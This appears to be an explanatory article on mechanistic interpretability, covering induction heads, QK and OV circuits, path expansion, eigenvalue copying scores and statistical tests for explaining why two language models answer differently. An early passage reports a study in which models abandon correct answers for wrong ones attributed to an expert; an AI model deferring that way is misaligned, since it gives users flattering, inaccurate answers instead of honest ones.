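# Explaining why language models behave differently by analysing induction heads and other attention circuits

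## What has to be explained when two models answer differently

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability inspect and alter the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it arrives at its outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns attention circuits, which are small groups of attention heads (the components that move information from one word of a text to another) that together perform an identifiable computation. The best known is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described it in 2021. Most studies of circuits explain one behaviour of one model. When two models respond differently to the same instruction, an explanation must also identify which internal parts are responsible for the difference.

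### A constructed example

In this invented example, two chat models, A and B, receive the same 400 prompts. Every prompt begins "Answer in French" and then asks in English for a single word, such as the colour of the sky or the opposite of hot. A replies in French to 328 prompts (82%) and B to 264 (66%).

Gaps of this size are common among real models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with a prompt that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. Google's Gemma switched to that answer in 66.0% of the trials where it had been right without the hint, while Claude and Qwen did so in 37.0%. But the rates depended heavily on wording. When the prompt attributed the same wrong answer to an AI, Claude's rate was 1.3%.

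"Model A follows instructions better" is too vague to explain until it specifies the kind of instruction, the set of prompts and the scoring rule. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested their own open model and several others on two instruction-following benchmarks. On IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, their Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 93.8 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5. On IFBench, the same two models scored 68.1 and 37.3. Anyone explaining the difference between them would first have to choose between a gap of about 7 points and a gap of about 31.

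### What happens inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. First, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. The network then uses this number to look up the token's vector, called its embedding, in a table.

From there on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then

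$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(These equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) The final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers added, and within a layer the heads' outputs also add up. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to an answer.

An attention head computes three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. At position $t$ the head compares its query with the key of every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

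$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at $t$. Later positions are out of reach, because a mask blocks them. Word order enters here too: as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, modern models usually encode position in the queries and keys, where older ones added it to the embeddings.

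The MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. In the French example, only attention heads can carry information from the word "French", near the start of the prompt, to the end, where the answer comes. The difference between A and B could still lie in an MLP layer, because B's heads may deliver the instruction correctly to an MLP layer that makes less use of it.

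After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Because no position can attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from step to step, and the software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. When the model produces the tenth word of a reply, the new position can access the instruction directly only through the cached keys and values of the instruction's tokens.

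### From base model to instruct model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected material such as mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents. The resulting base model continues text, and any resemblance to an assistant is a side effect of its training text.

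Post-training makes an instruct model out of it, commonly in three stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives compact definitions of each:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model produce its own responses and rewards those that pass a fixed check, for example whether the final number is right.

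A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and it allows comparisons that can't be made with finished models alone. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how two Olmo 3 models are trained from a shared base that has already had a round of SFT on worked reasoning. The Instruct model then gets instruction SFT, DPO and RLVR, while the Think model gets its own DPO and RLVR. The two models share a pretraining run and the first round of SFT, so any difference between them must come from the later training. The developers have released the checkpoints and data for all these stages. Outsiders can't do circuit analysis on a model they can reach only through a web interface, because they need to read and change its activations.

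### Stating the difference so that it can be tested

A response rate is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it needs a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical set. If a model follows the instruction on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $p$. The interval is 78.2% to 85.8% for A and 61.4% to 70.6% for B.

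Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a difference of 16 points, with an interval from 10.0 to 22.0. But both models saw the same prompts, so Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt. Suppose both replied in French to 240 prompts, only A to 88, only B to 24, and neither to 48. The variance of the prompt-level differences is then about 0.255, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.255/400}$, or 2.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 11.1 and 20.9. This requires no extra prompts, and the interval is narrower because the two models tend to reply in French to the same prompts.

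A gap of 16 points is well outside the noise, but smaller gaps often aren't. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, a gap of 2 points is frequently within the noise even on a few thousand items. In Miller's worked example, detecting a gap of 3 points four times out of five takes about 969 questions.

Treating related prompts as independent can also make a difference look more certain than it is. If the 400 prompts were 40 questions in ten phrasings each, and a model's answer never changed with the phrasing, there would be only 40 independent observations, and the interval for the difference would run from just above zero to about 32 points. Miller advises against making sampling less random to reduce the uncertainty, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variance between questions.

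Rates are also crude, since they record only which side of a line each answer fell on. The logit difference records how far from the line it was. Take the sky prompt, assume that "bleu" and "blue" are single tokens, and suppose the models produce these logits where the answer begins:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "bleu" | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Logit of "blue" | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| Logit difference | 2.0 | −0.5 |
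| Odds of "bleu" against "blue" | 7.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, so the odds between two tokens are $e$ to the power of their logit difference. The two models' logit differences are 2.5 apart on this prompt, so their odds differ by a factor of about 12. Comparing the logits 14.2 and 11.0 directly would be meaningless, because adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves every probability unchanged.

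This measure has two advantages over the plain probability of "bleu". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both answers equally. A head that only signals that a colour comes next should not count as part of following the instruction. Probabilities also change very little near 0 and 1, even when the logit changes a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in its logit.

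The logit difference has a blind spot of its own, which is every token other than the two. If B tended to open with "Sure" and give the colour later, the table would miss it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ of the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives low probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so reported figures should include the direction. The two models also need the same vocabulary, which rules out many pairs from different companies. KL divergence measures how much two models differ but not in what respect, so differences in punctuation habits also count. It works best as a check that the logit difference has not missed the main difference between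 the models' predictions.

### Three places where the difference can arise

The simplest explanation is that the models received different text. A user types the same words to both, but each developer's software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens marking where the system's, the user's and the assistant's turns begin. It may also put a system prompt in front, with standing instructions from the service's operator. The tokenisers may split the words differently too. Suppose a line in B's system prompt tells it to reply in the language of the question, and deleting that line raises B from 66% to 80%. Then the line accounts for 14 points of the 16-point gap, and the other 2 could be noise, so there is no need to analyse circuits to explain the difference.

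Ettinger and colleagues' list of known problems in evaluating reinforcement learning includes cases where fixing the prompt template improved results more than the training did. So the first step is to print the exact token sequence each model receives. Making the sequences identical is not always fair, though, because a base model may never have learned what the chat markers mean. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that most of their base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, which distorts any comparison made in that format.

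If the two models still answer differently after controlling for the text, the difference may come from pretraining. Models with different data, sizes or architectures can acquire different mechanisms, or the same mechanism at different strengths, before any assistant training. The natural test is to compare the two base models on a plain-text prompt that both can continue sensibly.

Post-training can also make models with the same base behave differently. Gupta and colleagues describe two instruct models, made from the same Llama 3.1 base by different recipes, that differ in how strongly a hint at a wrong answer sways them. Where a developer has released checkpoints, one can run the 400 prompts on each and see at which stage the response rates diverge. The rates don't show what changed inside the model, because they would look the same whether that stage built something new or altered how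 strongly a mechanism from pretraining acts.

### What counts as an explanation

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a mechanistic analysis must deal with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. They also warn that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. Outputs alone, however many one collects, therefore cannot establish what a model is doing.

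Explaining why models A and B answer these prompts differently requires identifying something inside the networks that differs between them on these prompts, such as a head, a group of heads, a connection, or a direction in the residual stream. It also requires showing that some intervention on that same thing moves one model's behaviour toward the other's.

Some accurate observations about two models don't explain why they answer differently. "B ignores the instruction mainly when the question is long" may be true and could guide the search for an explanation, but it describes outputs and doesn't identify anything inside B. "A certain head puts 40% of its attention on the word 'French' in A and 15% in B" identifies an internal difference, but this is still only a correlation. The head might have no effect on the answer, or both percentages might result from something earlier in the network,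 such as a step that has already selected the language.

To go further, one could run B on the sky prompt while forcing that head to use the attention pattern it has in A. (Activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another, is the more general form of this.) Suppose B's logit difference rises from −0.5 to 1.0. The share of the gap that the intervention has closed is

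$$\frac{\text{B after the intervention} - \text{B before}}{\text{A} - \text{B before}} = \frac{1.0 - (-0.5)}{2.0 - (-0.5)} = 0.6.$$

That would be a good result, and there are comparable ones. Gupta and colleagues closed 61% to 73% of a gap by exchanging attention patterns between two checkpoints in six layers. There is no natural threshold at which such a share becomes an explanation, and a value of 0.6 still leaves 40% of the gap unexplained. The ratio is also unreliable when the two models are close together, since the denominator approaches zero, and it can exceed one or fall below zero.

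An intervention can make B answer like A without explaining why they differ. Adding a sufficiently strong "French" vector to B's residual stream would make it answer in French, as would many other crude interventions, whether or not they have anything to do with why B differs from A. The intervention therefore has to put the named part of B into the state it has in A, rather than any state that produces the result. Controls matter for the same reason. Exchanging the same number of random heads should close much less of the gap, and B's behaviour on unrelated prompts should stay roughly as it was.

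The exchange should also run the other way, with B's pattern put into A. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and stress that neither property implies the other. Putting A's pattern into B tests whether the pattern is enough to produce A's behaviour there, while the reverse tests whether A's behaviour depends on that pattern. A may well behave the same without it if other heads do the same job. They add that any such result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it, so a head that explains why the models differ on "Answer in French" may not explain why they differ on "Answer in one sentence".

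## Reading one attention head from its weights

Elhage and colleagues showed how to read from a head's weights, without running the model, which tokens the head tends to attend to and which next tokens it then makes more likely. They developed the method on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. It covers the whole computation of a one-layer toy model but only part of what a head does in a real model, and other researchers have since measured how large that part is.

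### Where a head attends and what it writes

Software usually computes all the heads of a layer together. It stacks their averaged value vectors into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. This makes the heads look entangled, but the large matrix is just a row of smaller blocks, one per head. If $r^h$ is the averaged value vector of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ is its block, then

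$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h.$$

This is why the heads' outputs add up, and why one can read each head on its own.

A head's queries, keys and values come from three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues point out that these and the output matrix $W_O$ only ever act in pairs. Let $x_s$ be the residual stream at position $s$, and $x$ the matrix with all the positions side by side. Leaving out the mask and the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention pattern is

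$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x),$$

and the head's output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s.$$

Elhage and colleagues divide the head into two circuits. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it writes once it attends somewhere. In most of their models, the stream has 768 numbers per position and each query, key and value has 64. Both products are therefore 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

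A head can contribute differently in two models because of its QK circuit or its OV circuit. The invented head puts 40% of its attention on "French" in model A and 15% in model B. Suppose that full attention to that word would add 3.0 to the logit difference between "bleu" and "blue" in both models. The head then contributes 1.2 through that word in A and 0.45 in B, and the gap comes entirely from the QK circuit. Now suppose that the head puts 40% of its attention on "French" in both models, but full attention would add 3.0 in A and only 1.1 in B. The contributions are almost the same as before, 1.2 and 0.44, but the gap now comes from the OV circuit, so giving B the attention pattern from A would not change its contribution.

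The softmax prevents further algebraic simplification. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run only records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing them again. The output is the same, but the patterns are now fixed numbers. Leaving normalisation aside, an attention-only model has no other nonlinearity, so the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and one can compute each token's contribution separately and add them up.

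Freezing the attention patterns leaves unexplained how they formed, which is sometimes the interesting part. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. Answering the question consists entirely of selecting which of the listed answers to attend to. They think the core remaining problem is explaining how attention patterns form.

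### Multiplying out a small model

A transformer with no layers at all looks up a token's embedding and unembeds it immediately. If $W_E$ holds the embeddings and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the whole model is

$$T = W_U W_E,$$

a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Since no information moves between positions, the prediction can depend only on the current token. The best such a model can do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning the log-probability of each token given the one just before it. The same product also appears in the equations of larger models. There it often covers pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

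With one attention layer, the residual stream at position $t$ is the token's embedding plus what the heads add. Let $e_t$ be the vector that has a one in the place of the token at position $t$ and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, e_s.$$

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which is identical to the zero-layer model, and each head adds one more term. Models with more layers also have terms in which one head uses an earlier head's output. The attention scores expand in the same way, so the score between the tokens at $t$ and $s$ is $e_t^T\, W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\, e_s$.

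Two tables now describe each head completely. $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ lists how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. The rows and columns of both tables correspond to tokens, so the tables can also be used to compare models. Comparing $W_{OV}$ number by number between two separately trained models is meaningless because the residual stream has no fixed axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But if the two models share a vocabulary, the entry from "French" to "bleu" has the same meaning in both.

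Together, the two tables describe a head as a list of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … destination, output". The destination is the current token, the source is an earlier token to which the head attends, and the output is a possible next token whose logit the head changes. In one of Elhage and colleagues' examples, the source is "Israel", the destination is "K" and the output is "nes", the second piece of "Knesset". Many other skip-trigrams involve copying, where the output is the source token or something close to it. For example, the tokeniser often stores a name like " Ralph" as one token when a space precedes it but splits it into "R" and "alph" otherwise. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

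With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their grasp of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because they understand each step of the algorithm but nobody could hold all of it in mind.

Reading skip-trigrams one at a time can also mislead, because source tokens compete for attention. Suppose the current token is "in", and the head's scores are 2 for an earlier "keep" and 0 for the only other token. The softmax gives "keep" 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 4 is added, the share of "keep" drops to 12%, although no weight connecting "keep" and "in" has changed. The effect of a skip-trigram thus depends on what else is in the text, and a one-layer model can compute functions that no sum of skip-trigrams can. The tables give a good idea of what a head can do, but predicting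 what it will do on a given prompt also requires looking at the prompt.

### An error that follows from the weights

A head stores each skip-trigram in two separate pieces. The attention depends on the source and the destination, and the effect of that attention depends on the source and the output. For a source $a$, destination $b$ and output $c$, the head's contribution is roughly

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c).$$

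No factor contains both $b$ and $c$, so once the head attends to the source, its effect on the next token does not depend on the destination token.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Take a text with "keep" a few words back, and a head that should help with both phrases. In these made-up numbers, the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "keep" when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Full attention to "keep" adds 3.0 to the logit of "mind" and 2.0 to that of "bay". Multiplying gives the head's contribution in each case:

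| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (attention 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| "at" (attention 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The head correctly raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". It even adds more to "bay" after "in" than after "at". Choosing other numbers can't fix this, because the product of the two correct entries always equals the product of the two wrong ones (here, 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.2 × 1.2). A head therefore can't make both correct entries large while keeping both wrong ones small.

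Other parts of the model can compensate. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, including those without "keep". Using a separate head for each phrase would be a cleaner solution. If one model handled both phrases with a single head and another used two, the weights would show why only the first tends towards "keep in bay".

Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models, though they said they had slightly favoured interesting examples when choosing which to print. They did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy, and they expected other effects to partly mask them in larger models. The errors are an early example of odd behaviour explained from a model's weights, though they are trivial in themselves. Someone who saw only the outputs would have little reason to connect an inflated probability of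 "keep in bay" with the model's success at "keep at bay".

### Testing a head for copying

Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries per table, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that would summarise one. They concentrated on copying, which they could recognise in the OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ because a copying head maps a token to itself. Their test uses eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if

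$$Mv = \lambda v.$$

Here $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens, such as all plural words or the various spellings of one word. If $\lambda$ is real and positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture.

The calculation is cheaper than it looks. $M$ is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, and multiplying them in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. To get a single score, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

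$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. A random matrix should score near 0, since it has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive eigenvalues, and reading the largest table entries by hand led to the same conclusion.

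Positive eigenvalues still don't prove that a head copies. Consider an invented vocabulary of two tokens with the table

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix},$$

where each column is the token the head attends to and each row is the token whose logit changes. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is a perfect 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal (here −1 + 4 = 3), and the diagonal holds each token's effect on itself. A positive total therefore only guarantees that tokens raise themselves on average.

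Elhage and colleagues considered alternatives, such as counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These gave similar results, but none seemed to them a fully reliable definition, partly because copying has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that pass on the gender, number or tense of nearby words, which is a kind of copying even though no particular token reappears. The eigenvalue measure does have some support from heads' behaviour. In small attention-only models, it correlates well with a copying score taken from heads' activity on text, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

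The diagonal of the OV table can also reveal the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a single head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with MLP layers. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits fall most. When the model is about to predict a token that has already occurred, the QK circuit makes the head attend to the earlier occurrence. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

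### What the simplifications cost in a real model

The equations above leave out parts of the transformer, most importantly the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion can't multiply through these layers because they are nonlinear, and they remain nonlinear even when attention patterns are frozen. They also change the input to later heads. A head in the eleventh layer receives a residual stream that ten earlier layers have altered, so the raw embedding $W_E$ may no longer be the right input for its tables.

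McDougall and colleagues dealt with this by passing every embedding through the first MLP layer and using the result as the effective embedding. They then tested the head on ordinary text. In 78.2% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. In a stricter test, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with the original ones by KL divergence. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. This is an impressive figure for one head out of 144, but the analysis did not use weights alone, since they had to run the model to find which tokens it was predicting most strongly at each position.

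First-layer heads are easier to read from their weights, because no earlier layer has altered their input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) decomposes GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model, and uses the weights to explain why its heads favour nearby tokens and how they help join the pieces of a split word.

Raw embeddings work better in deep models than one might expect. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested the OV tables of six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, on lists of word pairs, such as English words and their French translations. A head's score for a list is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the outputs the head raises most for the first. The study compared these scores with what the heads wrote when Llama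 3.1 8B processed short prompts. For English to French, the correlation was 0.71 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.68 when it attended normally. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36, so some heads evidently do something different in context.

Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the model needed the heads they had found. Removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. This is strong evidence that the tables can identify heads the model needs, even if they don't fully describe those heads.

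The two tables contain only token identities, so position has to be analysed separately. In the one-layer models, a few heads depend mainly on position, such as one that attends to the current or previous token regardless of what it is. Many current models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score between two tokens changes with the distance between them, and each head effectively has a different QK table for every distance.

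Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, matter less. Elhage and colleagues drop them because they are equivalent to ordinary weights acting on an extra coordinate fixed at one. A bias on the values matters little because attention weights sum to one, so the head adds the same vector wherever it attends. A bias on the queries can matter more because it favours certain source tokens regardless of the current token, and the QK table above omits it. McDougall and colleagues found that the query and key biases made little difference for their head, but this may not hold for other heads, so anyone comparing two models would have to check the biases in both.

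Layer normalisation is the step that rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream at that position, the division by $\sigma$ can't be folded into the neighbouring weights, though everything else can. Removing one head's output therefore changes $\sigma$ too. This hardly matters for the tables in the one-layer toy model, since each embedding can be normalised once in advance. In deeper models, researchers usually record $\sigma$ during a run and hold it fixed.

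Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error. For every head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the direct contribution to the correct token's logit with $\sigma$ held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed $\sigma$ and measured the actual change in the logit. The two figures differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of $\sigma$. This brought the error to zero, because the last step is then linear, and raised the model's prediction loss from 2.79 to 2.88 on one test set. Contributions like the 1.2 and 0.45 calculated earlier for A and B take $\sigma$ as fixed, so on real models they would be estimates to check by removing the head's output.

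Reading one head from its weights also assumes that a single head is the right unit to study. Elhage and colleagues noted that a head may have no weight on a skip-trigram because another head covers it. Jermyn and colleagues tested the assumption in an 18-layer model by training a substitute for an attention layer. The substitute was built from 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute typically needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well.

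Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found something similar from the weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into small parts with recognisable roles. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads. Even attending to the previous token, about the simplest thing a head can do, was spread across several heads. If A and B differ in one such part, comparing them head by head may show only small, scattered differences.

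## How two heads form an induction head, and how to detect one

A head in the second layer reads the residual stream after the first layer has added its outputs, so it can use information that an earlier head has moved. No head in a one-layer model can do this. Elhage and colleagues call it composition. In the small two-layer models they studied, the main use of composition seemed to be building induction heads.

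### Three kinds of composition

The kinds differ in which of the later head's vectors contains the earlier head's output:

- In Q-composition it is the query, so what a position searches for can depend on tokens other than its own.
- In K-composition it is the key, so other positions can find a token by something other than the token itself, such as what came before it.
- In V-composition it is the value, so the later head passes on something that the earlier head had already moved.

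V-composition is the least interesting of these. If one head moves information from position 3 to position 5 and a later head moves it from 5 to 9, the pair acts like a single head that moves it from 3 to 9. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, in ways that no single head can reproduce.

The weights indicate how strongly two heads compose. For K-composition between an earlier head $p$ and a later head $h$, the measure is

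$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h} W_{OV}^{p} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{p} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is near zero if $h$ does not read the part of the residual stream to which $p$ writes. Elhage and colleagues subtract what random matrices of the same shapes would give. In the model they analysed, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. That first-layer head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, which makes it a previous-token head.

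A software bug caused an error in their original chart of these values, and they later published a corrected one. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. When they removed the contribution of all virtual attention heads at once, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also trained their own two-layer models and again found K-composition with a previous-token head.

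### The induction algorithm

A model that never saw the name "Varga" in training can still predict it after the text "when Mrs Varga arrived, Mrs" by using the two heads in turn. In this example, each word and the comma is one token.

The previous-token head acts first. At every position it attends one step back and writes the identity of that token into the residual stream. By the second layer, each position therefore holds its own token and a record of its predecessor:

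| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Matches "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | when | none | no |
| 2 | Mrs | when | no |
| 3 | Varga | Mrs | yes |
| 4 | arrived | Varga | no |
| 5 | , | arrived | no |
| 6 | Mrs | , | no |

The induction head then makes its prediction from position 6. Its query there encodes the current token, "Mrs", and its keys encode the records in the third column. Only the key at position 3 matches, so the head attends to "Varga". Its OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "Varga". The identity of the token at position 3 entirely determines the head's output without affecting the attention score.

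The record has to be distinguishable from the token itself, or the query for "Mrs" would match position 2 as well. Adam Scherlis of Redwood says in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the previous-token head in his team's models copies token identities into a separate subspace of the residual stream. The induction head's QK circuit then maps them back to compare them with ordinary embeddings.

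If the previous-token head attends entirely to position $s-1$, this path adds the following to the induction head's score between positions $t$ and $s$:

$$e_t^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{p}\, W_E \right) e_{s-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets is a table with one row and one column per token. The algorithm works only if this table gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens and the head's OV table copies. Elhage and colleagues tested both tables with the eigenvalue measure they had used for copying, and every induction head scored near the positive extreme on both. They had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because strong composition only implies large entries, which could just as well have been negative for pairs of identical tokens.

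When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector at that position is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

One ordinary attention layer cannot run this algorithm. In the first layer, the key at "Varga" depends only on "Varga" and its position. It would be the same if the text had said "Professor Varga", so the score between "Mrs" and "Varga" can't reflect whether "Varga" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. A one-layer model can use skip-trigrams instead, but these fail for pairs that were rare or absent in training. Position doesn't help, because the earlier "Mrs" may be any distance back. One layer is enough only if the architecture is changed so that each key also includes the preceding token's key.

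Two models can repeat text equally well using different circuits, because two layers allow more than one way to build an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The later head uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends there. This mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, so models that encode position only in queries and keys cannot use it.

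The two-head account is incomplete even in a two-layer model. Scherlis's team replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one step back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

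### Same circuit, different strength

Suppose that models A and B both have this circuit and that both read a text with ten positions. One position matches and the other nine score 0. If the match scores $m$, it receives a share of the attention equal to

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + 9}.$$

In A the match scores 6, and the attention share is 403/412, or about 98%. In B it scores 2, and the share is 7.4/16.4, or about 45%. If full attention would add 5.0 to the correct token's logit in both models, the head adds 4.9 in A and 2.3 in B. This makes the odds of the correct token against a competing token that does not occur in the text about 14 times higher in A. Both models have an induction head, so checking only whether one is present would miss the cause of this difference.

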